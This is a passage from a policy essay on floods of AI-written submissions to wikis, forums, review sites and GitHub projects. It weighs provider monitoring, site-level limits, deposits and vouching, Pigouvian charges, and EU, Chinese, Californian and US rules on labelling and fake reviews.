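Even the research version may be less private than intended. In *CLIOPATRA*, Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) tested their own copy of Clio and extracted the medical history from up to 65% of the artificial patient chats they targeted. Anthropic has told them that it is exploring better filters and tighter access. It also had outside auditors test the data from a recent research programme, and the auditors could not identify any user. Annamalai and colleagues reply that the auditors assumed too weak an attacker.

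A search for coordinated accounts can also catch innocent people. Forty newcomers at a Wikipedia workshop might all ask for help with similar articles on the same afternoon, and their activity would look much like a spam network's. If spammers are rare, even an accurate detector flags many innocent users. Suppose 100 of 100,000 accounts belong to spammers, and a detector catches 95% of them but also flags 1% of everybody else. It flags 95 spammers and 999 innocent users, so only about 9% of the flagged accounts deserve a ban.

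Human reviewers can correct much of this, but their time is limited too. When Tamkin and colleagues used Clio to check Anthropic's other safety filters, they found that the filters often flagged requests for résumé help and for Dungeons & Dragons monster statistics.

In the second half of 2025, Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts, received 52,000 appeals and reversed 1,700 bans, about 3% of the number of appeals, according to its *System Trust and Reporting* (2026). That rate doesn't show how many bans were mistaken, because people who lose an account may switch to another chatbot instead of appealing. The total number of bans also covers every kind of violation, not only spam.

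### What the provider cannot see

This monitoring excludes certain organisations whose data Anthropic has agreed not to keep. A hospital or law firm has good reason to want such an agreement. Anthropic's safety runs of Clio also covered only part of the traffic from businesses that connect their own software to Claude. Companies that generate text in bulk are likely to connect this way, so monitoring may be weakest where it would be most useful. Anthropic describes a platform that served biologists in countries Anthropic does not serve, and that used a no-retention service to hide what its users were asking.

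The provider also can't track a text once the user copies it elsewhere. OpenAI could trace the six tweets because somebody had posted them publicly, word for word. Tracing them would have been harder if the user had rewritten them, or if they had been drafts that a wiki's editors rejected before publication. A watermark, a statistical pattern that software can recognise in a text, might help if it survived the editing.

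No provider sees what people do with its competitors' models. In April 2026 Anthropic found a network of more than 20 dating apps in which Claude played over 4,700 invented people, while other companies' models suggested replies and made pictures. The deception was "not visible from inside any exchange", and each company had only part of the evidence. In another case, ChatGPT refused to help plan a campaign against a Japanese politician. The same user later asked it to polish a progress report on the campaign, and OpenAI concluded that the campaign had gone ahead without ChatGPT. People can also run open-weight models on their own computers, where no provider monitors what they do.

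Companies partly make up for this by exchanging tips. Anthropic found the Kenyan tweets after OpenAI warned it about someone who had returned to ChatGPT despite an earlier ban. Tips work for known suspects, but to find a flood that nobody suspects yet, companies would have to pool the requests of ordinary customers, which would make the privacy problem much worse.

### Crowds with no organiser

The 35 people who send chatbot drafts to the hypothetical wiki each day have no connection with one another. Suppose they all use the same provider, which handles five million conversations a day and runs Clio on a random 100,000 of them. On average, the sample will contain

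35 × 100,000 / 5,000,000 = 0.7

of their drafts. The provider could analyse all five million for about $2,440 a day at Clio's 2024 price. It might then find a large group of people asking for encyclopedia articles, but most of them might be students, or people writing for a company's internal handbook. It still wouldn't know which 35 drafts were going to the same small wiki, or that the wiki had room for only 20 more.

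In the keyword case, Anthropic could remove the accounts because they were working together. But the wiki's contributors each made one reasonable request, so even if a company knew about the flood, closing their accounts would punish them for what strangers did. The same is true of customers who ask for help reviewing a café they actually visited, and of programmers who independently report the same bug. Account monitoring also doesn't help a forum whose members now take their questions to a chatbot, or readers who notice that everyone's answers sound alike.

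A provider could still tell sites what it sees. Anthropic recently let three outside research groups study about 250,000 conversations through Clio, without showing them the conversations themselves. A similar study could estimate how many people ask for reviews or wiki drafts, and the provider could warn moderators if the number is rising. These warnings would help Wikipedia more than a small forum, because Clio treats anything that could identify a small organisation as private, so its summaries would probably leave out the forum's name.

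## The case for defence by the sites themselves

The case for defence by the sites rests on their local knowledge. A wiki's editors can see in their queue a flood that a model provider would miss. They also know how many hours the volunteers have this week and which subjects still lack an article.

In *AI safety is not a model property*, the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor (2024) argue that the main defences against misuse belong where attackers use the text. Their example is phishing emails, which trick people into opening harmful files or web pages. A typical one tells an employee that a project deadline is near and asks them to click a link. The wording isn't malicious, and the harm comes from the linked page, which the attacker never shows to the model. A model could avoid writing phishing emails only by refusing to write emails at all, and marketing staff would then lose a useful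 tool. The main defences against phishing are email scanners and lists of dangerous web addresses, which have improved over two decades.

A model also lacks context when it is asked for a café review. "Excellent coffee and friendly staff" is fake if the user never went there, but the model gets the same request either way. The review site may at least have a record of who booked a table. With a wiki draft, the model lacks information about how many other drafts are waiting for review.

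The comparison with phishing also exposes a weakness in the argument. Email scanners work partly because a phishing email leads to something harmful that software can recognise. A sound wiki draft contains no dangerous link, so although the editors know the context, they have nothing to scan for. They mostly have to limit the number of submissions or ask more of the people who submit them.

O'Keefe (2024) replied in *AI safety is sometimes a model property* that some safety measures belong in the model and others in the system around it, and that blanket statements excluding either are unhelpful. Narayanan and Kapoor had already allowed exceptions, such as sexual images of children, which are harmful however they are used. The dispute is therefore partly about emphasis. On O'Keefe's view, a model handling a wiki draft could ask whether the sender has read the sources. A phisher would lie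 when questioned, but a student who wants to help would probably tell the truth.

Narayanan and Kapoor have since moved somewhat closer to this view. In *AI as Normal Technology* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2025), they still put the primary defences outside the model but grant that training can create "friction against casual threat actors". They oppose giving models much more context, because a model that judged people's intentions would need their personal data, which attackers could steal. That objection doesn't apply to giving a model a wiki's posting rules, which are public. By November 2026, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan favoured a broad range of defences that includes training, with society's resilience at the centre.

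Resilience is hard to organise. Kapoor and Narayanan explain in *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026) that it needs money and action from many separate decision-makers, whereas a government can restrict a few AI companies by itself. Forums and wikis have the same difficulty, since somebody has to set up the defences for each one.

### Ostrom's principles for a lasting commons

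Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had sustained a shared resource under their own rules. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), she drew eight design principles from them. Baltes and colleagues turn each principle into proposals for software projects.

A lasting commons has clear boundaries, so everyone knows who may use it and on what terms. Baltes and colleagues apply this to software projects with a rule about what a contribution must include before anyone reviews it. A form would ask contributors which AI tools they used, which parts they checked themselves and how they tested the result. Anyone reporting a bug would have to supply a test case that reproduces it.

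Rules should also suit local conditions. A documentation fix might need one sentence of explanation, while a change to the login code would need tests and a detailed explanation. When reviewers are short of time, every code change would need both. Another of Ostrom's principles is that the people who must follow the rules help write and revise them.

Monitoring works best when users do it themselves or employ people who answer to them. Software can do some of the work. If a contributor claims to have fixed a bug and supplies a test, the project can run that test on the old code, where it should fail. If the test passes, it doesn't detect the bug. A wiki could similarly check that every cited page exists before an editor opens the draft.

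Penalties should start small and grow with repeated offences. Baltes and colleagues would first return an incomplete contribution with a request for what is missing. Someone who kept breaking the rules, for instance by lying about AI use, would face a limit on open submissions or lose the right to merge code. A mild first step matters because many contributors mean well. Disputes should take little effort to settle, so a contributor who considers a rejection unfair could ask a designated maintainer to decide.

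Ostrom's last two principles are that outside authorities should respect a community's right to make its own rules, and that larger bodies should handle what the community cannot manage alone. In software, code-hosting companies would give projects control over incoming contributions, and foundations could collect figures on review time and show them to the makers of AI tools.

Baltes and colleagues have not tested these proposals, and they ask projects to measure review effort and defects before and after adopting them. They also point out that total review time grows with the number of contributions as long as a human has to check part of each one. Better preparation might let the hypothetical wiki's editors review 75 drafts a day, but at 120 a day they would have only six minutes for each. If submissions keep growing, a site will eventually have to limit their number.

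### Posting limits

On GitHub, which hosts much of the world's open-source software, outsiders propose changes to a project's code through pull requests. Developers merged about 25 million pull requests in January 2023 and more than 90 million a month by mid-2026, according to GitHub's *How pull request limits are cutting down the noise*. In 2026 GitHub introduced a cap, which projects can set from 1 to 1,000, on how many pull requests an outsider can have open in one project (*Limit open pull requests for users without write access*). A person who reaches the cap must close a pull request or get one merged before opening another. Pull requests from an AI agent count towards its user's limit, and maintainers can exempt people they trust. Choinière (2026), in *GitHub supports limiting open PRs per user*, chose a cap of 20 for the mapping software GRASS, aiming to stop any single user from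 flooding the project while not bothering regular collaborators.

A daily limit on drafts per person can bring the hypothetical wiki's intake below the number it can check, depending on how many people send the chatbot drafts. Suppose seven enthusiasts send all 35, five each a day. A limit of two each cuts their total to 14. With the 40 hand-written drafts, the wiki then receives 54 a day and can check 60, so it clears a backlog of 450 in 75 days. But if 35 people send one chatbot draft each a day, the limit doesn't reduce the total.

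A cap on undecided drafts, which is GitHub's method, also works against a crowd if the same people keep coming back. Suppose 75 regulars would each like to send a draft every day, but may have only one waiting. Once the editors have cleared the old backlog, the queue can never exceed 75 drafts, or a day and a quarter of work. Each person then sends a draft every 1.25 days, so chatbot drafts fall from 35 a day to 28, but hand-written ones also fall from 40 to 32. If the wiki exempts the hand-writers, they can send 40 again, which leaves 20 of the editors' 60 daily reviews for everyone else. No per-person limit helps if the 35 chatbot drafts come from new people every day.

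Limits also make people choose what to submit. In *Submission quotas as self-screening when manuscript production is cheap*, Lawford (2026) analyses journals whose authors can produce more papers than referees can read. Under a quota that authors can't trade, they submit the papers they rank highest, so referees benefit from the authors' knowledge of their work. But an author with an unusual number of good papers can't submit them all. Nicholas Tindle of the software project AutoGPT reported that the cap had made the team want to review pull requests again, in a comment that GitHub published to promote its feature.

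People can get round a cap on the number of submissions. *Want Better ML Reviews?* (2026), a position paper on machine-learning conferences, predicts that authors under a strict cap would take their names off lesser papers and let co-authors submit them. It expects caps without penalties for poor work to bring "at best, marginal relief". *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) warns, in an analysis of patents and academic papers, that people can also put more into each submission. If the wiki's 54 daily drafts grew longer and took 14 minutes each to check, the editors would need 756 minutes a day, but they have 720. GitHub acknowledges that its cap does nothing against a person who posts in hundreds of projects at once, and is exploring controls that would work across projects.

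### Deposits and fees

A refundable deposit discourages people who expect to be turned down. The sender pays when submitting a draft and gets the money back if the editors accept it. If the chance of acceptance is *p*, then

expected cost to the sender = (1 − *p*) × deposit.

Suppose the deposit is $5. A careful writer whose drafts pass 95% of the time loses an average of 25 cents per draft, while someone whose unchecked drafts pass 40% of the time loses $3. If 20 of the wiki's 35 chatbot users decide that a draft isn't worth $3, the wiki receives 55 drafts a day and the backlog shrinks by five a day, so clearing a backlog of 450 drafts would take 90 days.

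However, a deposit has little effect on sound drafts. If all 35 deserve acceptance, everyone gets the money back and the editors still receive 75 drafts a day. The wiki would then need a posting limit or a fee that it keeps. *Academic Conferences are Potentially Facing Denominator Gaming* (2026) reports that IJCAI, a large AI conference, adopted a submission fee for 2026, and warns that even a small fee can exclude researchers with little funding. Lawford shows that when manuscripts are abundant, a fee high enough to match a quota's effect on the load can price some authors out entirely. Volunteers may also dislike paying to contribute.

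### Disclosure rules and bans

A disclosure rule asks people to state whether and how they used AI. Editors can then decide which drafts need closer attention, and contributors who have to list the parts they checked may be more likely to check them. Editors still have to review each draft, though. Baltes and colleagues would demand the same evidence from everyone because, they note, nobody can verify that contributors have disclosed all their AI use.

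Labelling AI-written text helps readers less than one might expect. Weedon and colleagues cite research in which telling people that a text was AI-generated often changed their view of who wrote it but not how persuasive they found it. Even if readers ignored every labelled café review, those reviews would still make the star ratings less informative unless the site excluded them from the average.

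A ban on AI text lets moderators reject it without checking its facts, but this saves time only if they can recognise it quickly. On the wiki, fully checking the 40 hand-written drafts takes 480 minutes, which leaves 240 minutes to sort all 75 drafts, or 3.2 minutes each, assuming the moderators make no mistakes. A ban helps more if it deters people from sending chatbot drafts. With a ban, the wiki also loses any good drafts among the 35 written with chatbots. On Reddit, each community decides for itself, and many have banned AI slop.

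Some projects block contributions from strangers altogether. Since February 2026, GitHub has let maintainers turn off pull requests or accept them only from collaborators. It later added a similar restriction for issues, the posts in which people report bugs or suggest features (Visual Studio Magazine, *GitHub extends contribution controls from PRs to issues*, 2026).

### Vouching and proof of personhood

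A site can block submissions from strangers until a collaborator vouches for them. In February 2026 the programmer Mitchell Hashimoto released Vouch, a tool that checks each contributor against a plain-text list of names. Collaborators add people they trust by replying to them with the word "vouch", and can "denounce" others to block them. Vouch can automatically close submissions from anyone not on the list. Projects can also use one another's lists, so someone trusted in one can contribute to another. In the project's description, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Vouch* (2026), Hashimoto presents vouching as a substitute for the effort that used to filter out many poor contributions, and calls the system experimental.

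Unlike most posting limits, vouching can stop a crowd of unconnected strangers. But somebody has to get to know newcomers before they can contribute, which also takes volunteers' time. Shared lists may spread mistakes too, since other projects could shut out a person whom one project denounced unfairly.

Sites could instead require proof that each account belongs to a different person. *Personhood credentials* (2024) describes a digital credential that an organisation, such as a government, issues only once to each person. The organisation first checks that the applicant doesn't already have one, often using evidence from a real-life encounter that software can't fake. When the person joins a forum, the forum learns only that they hold a valid credential and, if they agree, that nobody has used it there before.

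A café owner with forty accounts would then be left with one, or with three if the review site accepted credentials from three issuers. The credential also makes posting limits and bans harder to evade. It doesn't show who wrote a text, so 35 real people could still paste in 35 chatbot drafts. Government issuers put privacy at risk, because a government may be able to force sites to hand over their records.

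Much of the harm from strict entry rules falls on newcomers. GitHub's *Welcome to the Eternal September of open source* (2026) warns that restrictions can hit well-meaning first-time contributors hardest, and the company keeps its controls optional for this reason. People disagree about how much of this harm to accept. *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025) asked machine-learning researchers about publishing rejected papers with their authors' names. About 45% preferred to deter slop even if this also deterred some legitimate papers, and 38% preferred to keep the legitimate papers.

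Sites that wait to defend themselves also risk losing genuine contributors. In the mathematical model of journals in *Certification under Cheap Generation* (2026), genuine authors keep participating while reviewers approve little junk, then stop abruptly once the amount approved passes a threshold. The collapse is stable, so reducing the junk to its earlier level might not bring them back. The paper advises journals to track participation and approved junk instead of average quality, which can rise while total output falls. This seems useful for a wiki with strict entry rules, where the remaining drafts may look excellent because few people are still writing.

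### Ranking, advertising and the platforms' own interests

A site can also accept a text but give it less influence. If the review site from the earlier example counted each generic review as half a review, the visible gap between the two cafés would grow from 0.70 to 0.82 stars. If a moderator misjudged a review, halving its weight would do less damage than deleting it, because a real customer who writes blandly would still have half a vote.

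Where people post for money, a platform can stop paying them. According to Weedon and colleagues, advertising rates on YouTube reportedly range from about $1 per thousand views in Pakistan to $5–7 in the United States, so people in poorer countries can profit by mass-producing videos for American viewers. By mid-2025 YouTube had stopped sharing advertising revenue with channels that clearly automated the production of slop, and in early 2026 it announced plans to extend its anti-spam tools. Ending revenue sharing leaves AI videos on the site but removes one reason to make them in bulk. It has no effect on people who submit wiki drafts or café reviews unpaid.

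The attention a video attracts can be worth more to its maker than the advertising revenue. A teenager in Burkina Faso made an AI-generated video of an invented coup in France, which got more than 12 million views on Facebook but earned only €7. The teenager then used the publicity to sell lessons in making AI videos for about €10 an hour. To discourage this, a platform would have to change what it recommends as well as whom it pays.

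Platforms may not want to keep AI-written text out. Those that sell advertising earn money from views of content regardless of its quality. Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, has launched Vibes, a feed of AI-generated content. In October 2025 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, told investors that AI-generated content would define the next generation of social media, after posts from friends and then from professional creators. Reddit's volunteer moderators delete AI posts while the company explores AI features of its own. Such sites earn revenue from additional posts that volunteers have to check.

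The incentive to accept more content has limits. OpenAI's Sora app, which offered only AI-generated video, peaked at about a million users, then fell below 500,000, and cost roughly $1 million a day. OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would close the app. Weedon and colleagues caution that AI content still seems to thrive when platforms mix it with human posts. Search engines and review sites have more to lose, because people use them to find something good and may leave if they can't. Even GitHub, which sells Copilot, an AI tool that can open pull requests, built limits on pull requests when maintainers complained.

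Even a willing site needs money or volunteers' time to defend itself. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that defence outside the model imposes "a great cost on the rest of society". They think AI developers should bear some of that cost, since developers profit from the beneficial uses, but in 2024 they saw no legal tool that could force developers to do so.

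## The case for law and for making producers bear the cost

Someone who submits an AI-written draft leaves editors to check it and readers to deal with any mistakes that get through. Holding back a weak draft saves the editors twelve minutes but doesn't benefit the sender, so even people who like the wiki will tend to submit too many weak drafts. AI companies have the same problem. If one company's chatbot questions customers before it writes a café review, some may switch to a rival, while the benefit goes to review sites and their readers.

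Ronald Coase argued in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960) that people can settle such conflicts by bargaining if it takes little time and money. But negotiating with each stranger who sends a draft would take an editor longer than twelve minutes. Voluntary codes of conduct take less effort but are weak. Weedon and colleagues describe one for the use of AI by political parties in Quebec. In March 2026, the province's legislature unanimously urged all its parties to follow it. The only risk to a party that ignores the code is public criticism, which an anonymous forum poster would not face.

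### A charge equal to the checking cost

In *The Economics of Welfare* (1920), Arthur Pigou proposed taxing activities that impose costs on other people. If the tax equals the cost to others, people continue only when the activity is worth more to them than its total cost to themselves and others.

Suppose that an hour of anyone's time is worth $15. The minute it takes to produce a chatbot draft then costs the sender 25 cents, and the 12 minutes of checking cost the editors $3. Of the 35 people who send chatbot drafts to the hypothetical wiki each day, suppose that 15 value sending one at $1 and the other 20 at $5. Each of them sends a draft if

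value to the sender > cost of making it + charge.

Without a charge, all 35 send their drafts. A $3 charge raises the sender's total cost per draft to $3.25, so 15 people stop and 20 carry on. If the people who write 40 drafts a day by hand are also willing to pay, the wiki receives 60 drafts a day, the number its editors can check.

However, the right charge is lower if readers benefit from the drafts. If each draft is worth $2.50 to readers, its net cost to other people is only 50 cents. At a charge of 50 cents, the 15 would send their drafts, for a total gain of 25 cents per draft. A charge of $3 would therefore keep out worthwhile articles. To set the right charge, an official would have to know what readers gain from an article nobody has checked yet, and would have to track the queue, since a draft costs less when the editors have time to spare than when 450 others are waiting.

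Collecting the charge is even harder. A government that taxed each post would have to trace anonymous senders in many countries for a few dollars each. It could tax AI companies instead, but the tax, like the price rise considered earlier, would have to cover every conversation. The 35 drafts cost the editors $105 a day. Spread over the five million daily conversations of the provider in the earlier example, that is about 0.002 cents per conversation. Even if a thousand wikis had the same problem, the tax would be only two cents. That would pay for the checking, but hardly anyone would send fewer drafts. To deter the 15 senders, the tax would have to exceed 75 cents per conversation.

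A tax on AI companies is better suited to compensating the people who check posts than to reducing the flood of AI-written text. A charge meant to deter people has to apply where they post, and the site is best placed to collect it.

### Marking and disclosure in the European Union

Lawmakers have mostly required labels instead of charges. Under Article 50(2) of the European Union's AI Act, companies that offer systems for generating text, images, audio or video must mark the output so that software can recognise it as artificial. This duty has applied to new systems since 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) gave companies until 2 December 2026 to comply for systems already on the market, so the duty now covers those too.

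The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), which independent experts drafted, sets out how companies can comply. Images and videos generally need two kinds of mark, but plain text needs only a watermark, since it can't carry metadata (information stored alongside a file's content). Companies have to watermark plain text only if it is longer than 200 tokens (about 150 words). Many café reviews are shorter than that, although most wiki drafts are not.

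The marking duty helps software projects less, because the Commission's guidelines of July 2026 exclude source code, according to *EU finalises transparency rules for AI generated content* (2026), a summary by the law firm Paul Weiss. The guidelines also exclude ordinary spelling and grammar corrections, which seems sensible, since moderators would learn little from a mark on every text with a corrected comma.

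Companies must also offer a free tool that detects their marks. But because watermarks are less reliable in plain text, the code lets companies restrict text detection to verified experts with a legitimate need. It lists regulators, journalists, fact-checkers, researchers and civil society organisations, among others, but does not mention forum or wiki moderators. The Wikimedia Foundation, the charity that hosts Wikipedia, could presumably qualify as a civil society organisation, but a few volunteers who run a tax forum might find it harder to qualify.

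Two other parts of the code could help moderators. Companies must make their watermark detectors work together by 2 February 2027, so that nobody has to try each one in turn. A company may keep a log of its models' output and check submitted texts against it, which could identify even a short review if the user had pasted it word for word. According to Freshfields' *EU AI Act Unpacked #33* (2026), the first draft of the code required logging where necessary, but the final version makes it optional. Privacy is a good reason for caution, because a log of everything a chatbot writes would contain many people's private letters.

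Companies can choose whether to sign the code, but they must obey Article 50 either way. Those that don't sign must show that their own measures are adequate, and a company that breaks the rules risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide turnover, whichever is greater. By 18 November 2026, 266 organisations had signed at least one of the code's two sections, according to the European Commission (2026). Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI had signed the section on marking.

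Article 50(4) covers people and organisations that use AI systems, which the Act calls deployers. Since August 2026, deployers who publish AI-generated text to inform the public on matters of public interest have had to disclose that AI produced it. Paul Weiss reports that the guidelines define public interest broadly, including health, consumer safety and cultural developments, but excluding fiction and product descriptions. Deployers don't have to make the disclosure if a competent person has reviewed the text and someone takes editorial responsibility for it. Correcting spelling or glancing over the text doesn't count as a review.

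This duty doesn't cover most of the people who send drafts to a wiki. The AI Act's definition of a deployer excludes anyone using AI for a personal, non-professional activity, such as a hobbyist writing about local railways. The duty doesn't normally fall on the site either. Under the draft guidelines, according to the law firm Covington, a platform that merely passes on other people's AI content isn't a deployer, because it has no authority over the system that generated it. An advertising agency that publishes unreviewed articles about public health does have to label them, however many it publishes.

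Article 50(1) may prove more useful to moderators as more people post through agents. It requires the makers of AI systems that deal directly with people to make sure those people know they are dealing with an AI. Under the guidelines, an agent must also disclose whom it is acting for. If an agent named its user when discussing its draft with a wiki's editors, the editors could count the draft towards that person's limit.

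None of these duties limits how much text a provider may generate. A provider that watermarks everything may still produce 35,000 sound drafts for the same wiki, and the editors would have to spend the usual 12 minutes checking each one.

### Labels in China and California

China's *Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content*, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and three other agencies issued in March 2025, have applied since 1 September 2025. Providers must add a visible notice to text from chatbots and writing tools and put a hidden label in a file's metadata. People who post generated content must declare it, and platforms must give them a way to do so. Platforms must also check the metadata and tell readers if content is, may be or appears to be AI-generated.

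These rules therefore cover the honest hobbyist whom the EU's disclosure duty leaves out. However, text copied from a chatbot into a forum loses the file's metadata, so the platform has to rely on the poster's declaration or its own detection. A provider may also supply text without the visible notice if a user asks for it, but it must first explain the user's responsibilities and must keep records for at least six months. The rules don't limit how many labelled drafts people may send.

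California's AI Transparency Act (2024) does even less for forums, because it requires companies to mark AI-generated images, video and audio but not text such as posts or wiki drafts. Companies whose generative AI systems have more than a million monthly users or visitors must put a hidden disclosure in that content, let users add a visible one and provide a free detection tool. A 2025 amendment postponed these duties to 2 August 2026 and gave large online platforms duties of their own from 2027.

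### The American rule on fake reviews

The US Federal Trade Commission's rule on consumer reviews and testimonials, in force since October 2024, targets deception. It forbids businesses to write, buy or sell reviews, including AI-generated ones, that are attributed to people who don't exist or who never used the product. It also forbids them to pay for reviews on condition that they are favourable. Courts can impose civil penalties of more than $50,000 per violation on businesses that knowingly break the rule. In December 2025 the commission sent warning letters to ten companies about possible violations.

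The rule clearly applies to a café owner who generates forty reviews by imaginary customers, but not to forty real customers who each ask a chatbot for "a nice review" of a coffee they drank. Their generic paragraphs dilute the ratings just as much, but it would be hard to extend the rule to them because they have told the truth, and a consumer-protection agency has little reason to punish bland writing.

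The commission has also tried to hold a toolmaker responsible. In 2024 it accused Rytr, an AI writing service, of providing a tool that produced detailed reviews with little input from the user. According to the complaint, some subscribers had generated tens of thousands of reviews. The resulting order banned Rytr from offering a review-writing service. In December 2025 the commission set the order aside, concluding that the complaint had not met the law's requirements and that the order unduly burdened AI innovation. The case shows how hard it is to hold a toolmaker responsible for text that may be honest or fake depending on who posts it.

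### A duty to assess the total effect

The EU's Digital Services Act comes closer to dealing with aggregate harm. It requires online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to assess the systemic risks of their services every year and take reasonable steps to reduce them. These risks include the spread of illegal content and harm to public debate, and the assessment must cover whether automated exploitation of the service makes them worse. A large review site could reasonably examine bulk-generated reviews as a form of automated exploitation, but a backlog of sound wiki drafts doesn't fit any of the listed risks well.

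The duty also falls on the sites that receive the text. Wikipedia is large enough for the Act to apply, so its host has to pay for an assessment. A small forum is exempt from the duty but gets no help.

Lawmakers could ask AI companies to make a similar assessment. The AI Act already requires the makers of the most capable models to assess systemic risks, but Sweden's National Board of Trade pointed out that the EU's rules don't cover the cumulative effects of lawful systems. A wider duty might require each provider to publish monthly estimates of how many wiki drafts, reviews and bug reports its models write. A tool such as Clio could produce these estimates, which could help lawmakers decide how much each company should contribute to the cost of checking.

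### Payments to the commons

AI companies also impose costs on shared sites when they collect training data. *Generative AI and the Future of the Digital Commons* (Noroozian, Aldana et al., 2025) cites figures that the Wikimedia Foundation published in April 2025. Crawlers, programs that copy pages in bulk, accounted for 65% of the foundation's most expensive traffic, and the bandwidth used to download images and other media had grown by 50% since January 2024. Noroozian and colleagues ask whether hosts of free content are in effect subsidising AI development, and they count extra moderation work among the burdens.

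*AI and The Enclosure of the Scientific Commons* (Williams, 2026) compares AI companies' training on public material to the enclosure of English common land, when landowners turned shared fields into private property. The companies hope to earn trillions of dollars from models trained largely on this material. Williams estimates that only a few billion dollars are going back to the people who made it, mostly through Anthropic's settlement of about $1.5 billion with book authors. That settlement concerned copyright in books, so someone who spent ten years answering questions on a forum gets nothing from it for that work.

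One reply is that AI companies repay the commons with useful new material, much as a fertiliser company helps farmers. Williams accepts that some contributions are valuable, including new mathematical results, but objects that the companies are trying to amass fortunes from a largely non-commercial enterprise. Their motive seems less important than the net effect on the commons. A wiki gains from a profit-seeking company if the good articles are worth more than the work of checking what the company submits.

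Payment for bulk access is fairly easy to arrange because a site can measure how much a company downloads. The Wikimedia Foundation already sells large companies a faster, more reliable service through Wikimedia Enterprise, whose customers include Google, Microsoft and Meta. A small forum has less to offer and can't easily negotiate with such companies. If it blocks crawlers to pressure these companies, it may also shut out researchers and web archives, as Noroozian and colleagues warn.

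They also point out that a commons often has no single owner who could receive the money. A levy might avoid this problem. Many European countries add a charge to the price of copying devices or blank storage media and distribute the proceeds to artists through collecting societies. A similar fund for wikis and forums could pay for moderation software, servers or staff. It would need a rule for dividing the money, but dividing it by number of submissions would reward sites for letting in more AI-written text.

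Governments could also pay for checking from general taxation. Germany's publicly funded Sovereign Tech Agency already pays maintainers of important open-source software. The hypothetical wiki's backlog grows by 15 drafts a day, which take three hours to check, so a paid checker at $15 an hour would cost about $16,400 a year. If the number of chatbot drafts doubled to 70 a day, the backlog would grow by 50 drafts a day, and checking them would cost about $54,800 a year. Public money can relieve overworked volunteers, but it gives senders no reason to send less, so it would probably work best with a posting limit.

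### Free expression and the problem of defining quality

Charging for text also means charging for speech. In 1983 the US Supreme Court struck down a Minnesota tax on the paper and ink that newspapers used, because it singled out the press. A special tax on AI-written posts might fail for similar reasons, and it would most burden people who rely on AI to write in a second language or to cope with a disability. Supporters can reply that a general tax on AI companies' revenue doesn't single out any speaker, and that a private wiki can charge for submissions without the government restricting speech. Labels are milder because people can still publish whatever they like, but a compulsory label forces them to say something about how they wrote it.

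Any law against low-quality text would have to define quality. Weedon and colleagues describe research in which professional editors judged whether texts were slop. The judgments were subjective, but they consistently reflected how useful, accurate and well written a text was. Relevance and style mattered most in news articles, while accuracy and structure mattered most in answers to questions. Automated tools could not reliably reproduce the editors' judgments. A regulator would have to apply a standard that changes from site to site, and a government might be tempted to use it against its critics. Weedon and colleagues note that "fake news" began as a label for fabricated stories and became a partisan weapon.

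The best answer is to regulate conduct instead of quality. A law can ban running fifty accounts under false names, and no one would have to judge whether the posts are good. Weedon and colleagues favour looking at who is posting and how they behave, because the same poor video may come from a teenager trying out a tool or from a fraud network. This approach works against organised bulk posting, but there is no conduct to forbid when 35 people each send one draft under their own name.

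### Weak labels and national borders

Labels barely change how persuasive readers find a text. Weedon and colleagues add that people overlook labels on crowded pages, and that readers learn to ignore them because platforms sometimes label genuine material.

But moderators can use a label to sort drafts even if it has no effect on readers. Suppose the wiki puts labelled drafts in a separate queue. The editors check the 40 hand-written drafts first, which leaves time for 20 of the chatbot drafts. The backlog still grows by 15 a day, but only in the chatbot queue, so people who write by hand no longer wait behind it. This would help the wiki if senders declare their use of AI or the editors can detect the watermark.

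Senders in other countries make this less likely. The AI Act covers any company that offers its system in the EU, wherever the company is based. A large provider may watermark text for all its users instead of running separate versions, which could also help a wiki in Brazil. But the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba have not signed the code, and a European regulator has little power over a person abroad who runs an open-weight model with the watermark switched off. A wiki that receives that person's draft can't tell which country's law applied to it.

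## How much damage has been measured, and the case that it is small

People complained about floods of cheap writing long before chatbots, and much of that writing turned out to be harmless or useful. Scientific American's *The Slop Cycle* traces the pattern back to the printing press. British printers sold ballads and booklets for pennies, which brought news and stories to people who couldn't afford books. In the early 1700s, impoverished writers around London's Grub Street produced pamphlets and sensational stories. Samuel Johnson's 1755 dictionary defined "grubstreet" as shoddy work, although Johnson had once earned a living there, and Daniel Defoe and Jonathan Swift wrote for the same market. By 1908, about 8,000 five-cent cinemas were showing films non-stop. Many of the films were bad, but they helped immigrants learn English, and demand for them built up the film industry.

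Sceptics expect readers to adapt again. Deni Ellis Béchard, who wrote the article, is less sure, because slop now costs almost nothing to make, while other people have to spend attention on it and doubt what they read. The old examples also differ from a wiki's queue of submissions awaiting review, because nobody had to check a ballad before the printer could sell it, and readers who disliked the look of it didn't have to buy it.

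### Readers and buyers as filters

David Caswell, whose company builds AI tools for news publishers, compares AI slop to email spam, which was out of control until people learned to filter it. He predicts in the Reuters Institute's *AI-generated slop is quietly conquering the internet* that most of it will end up in a "vast underbelly" of the internet that few people see. Tony Stubblebine, who runs the blogging site Medium, said that most of the AI-written stories the company could detect in its feeds had no views, so it is hard to say whom they harmed.

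Stubblebine may well be right about Medium's readers, but a count of views leaves out the work of filtering, some of which Medium relies on human curators to do. The legal scholar Sandra Wachter, whom the Reuters Institute also interviewed, compares slop to empty cans thrown into a forest, which spoil the walk for everyone.

Sales are a better test than views, because buyers have to pay. CGTrader, a marketplace for the 3D models that architects and game designers use, began accepting AI-generated models around mid-2025. According to CGTrader's *3D Model Market Trends 2026* (2026), they soon made up about one in six uploads but earned only about $1 of every $90 in revenue. *‘Buyers aren’t yet opening their wallets’* (Rogelberg, 2026) adds that they accounted for 2.6% of sales. Of CGTrader's customers, 20% had tried an AI model and found it inadequate, while 5% had tried one and found it worked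 well.

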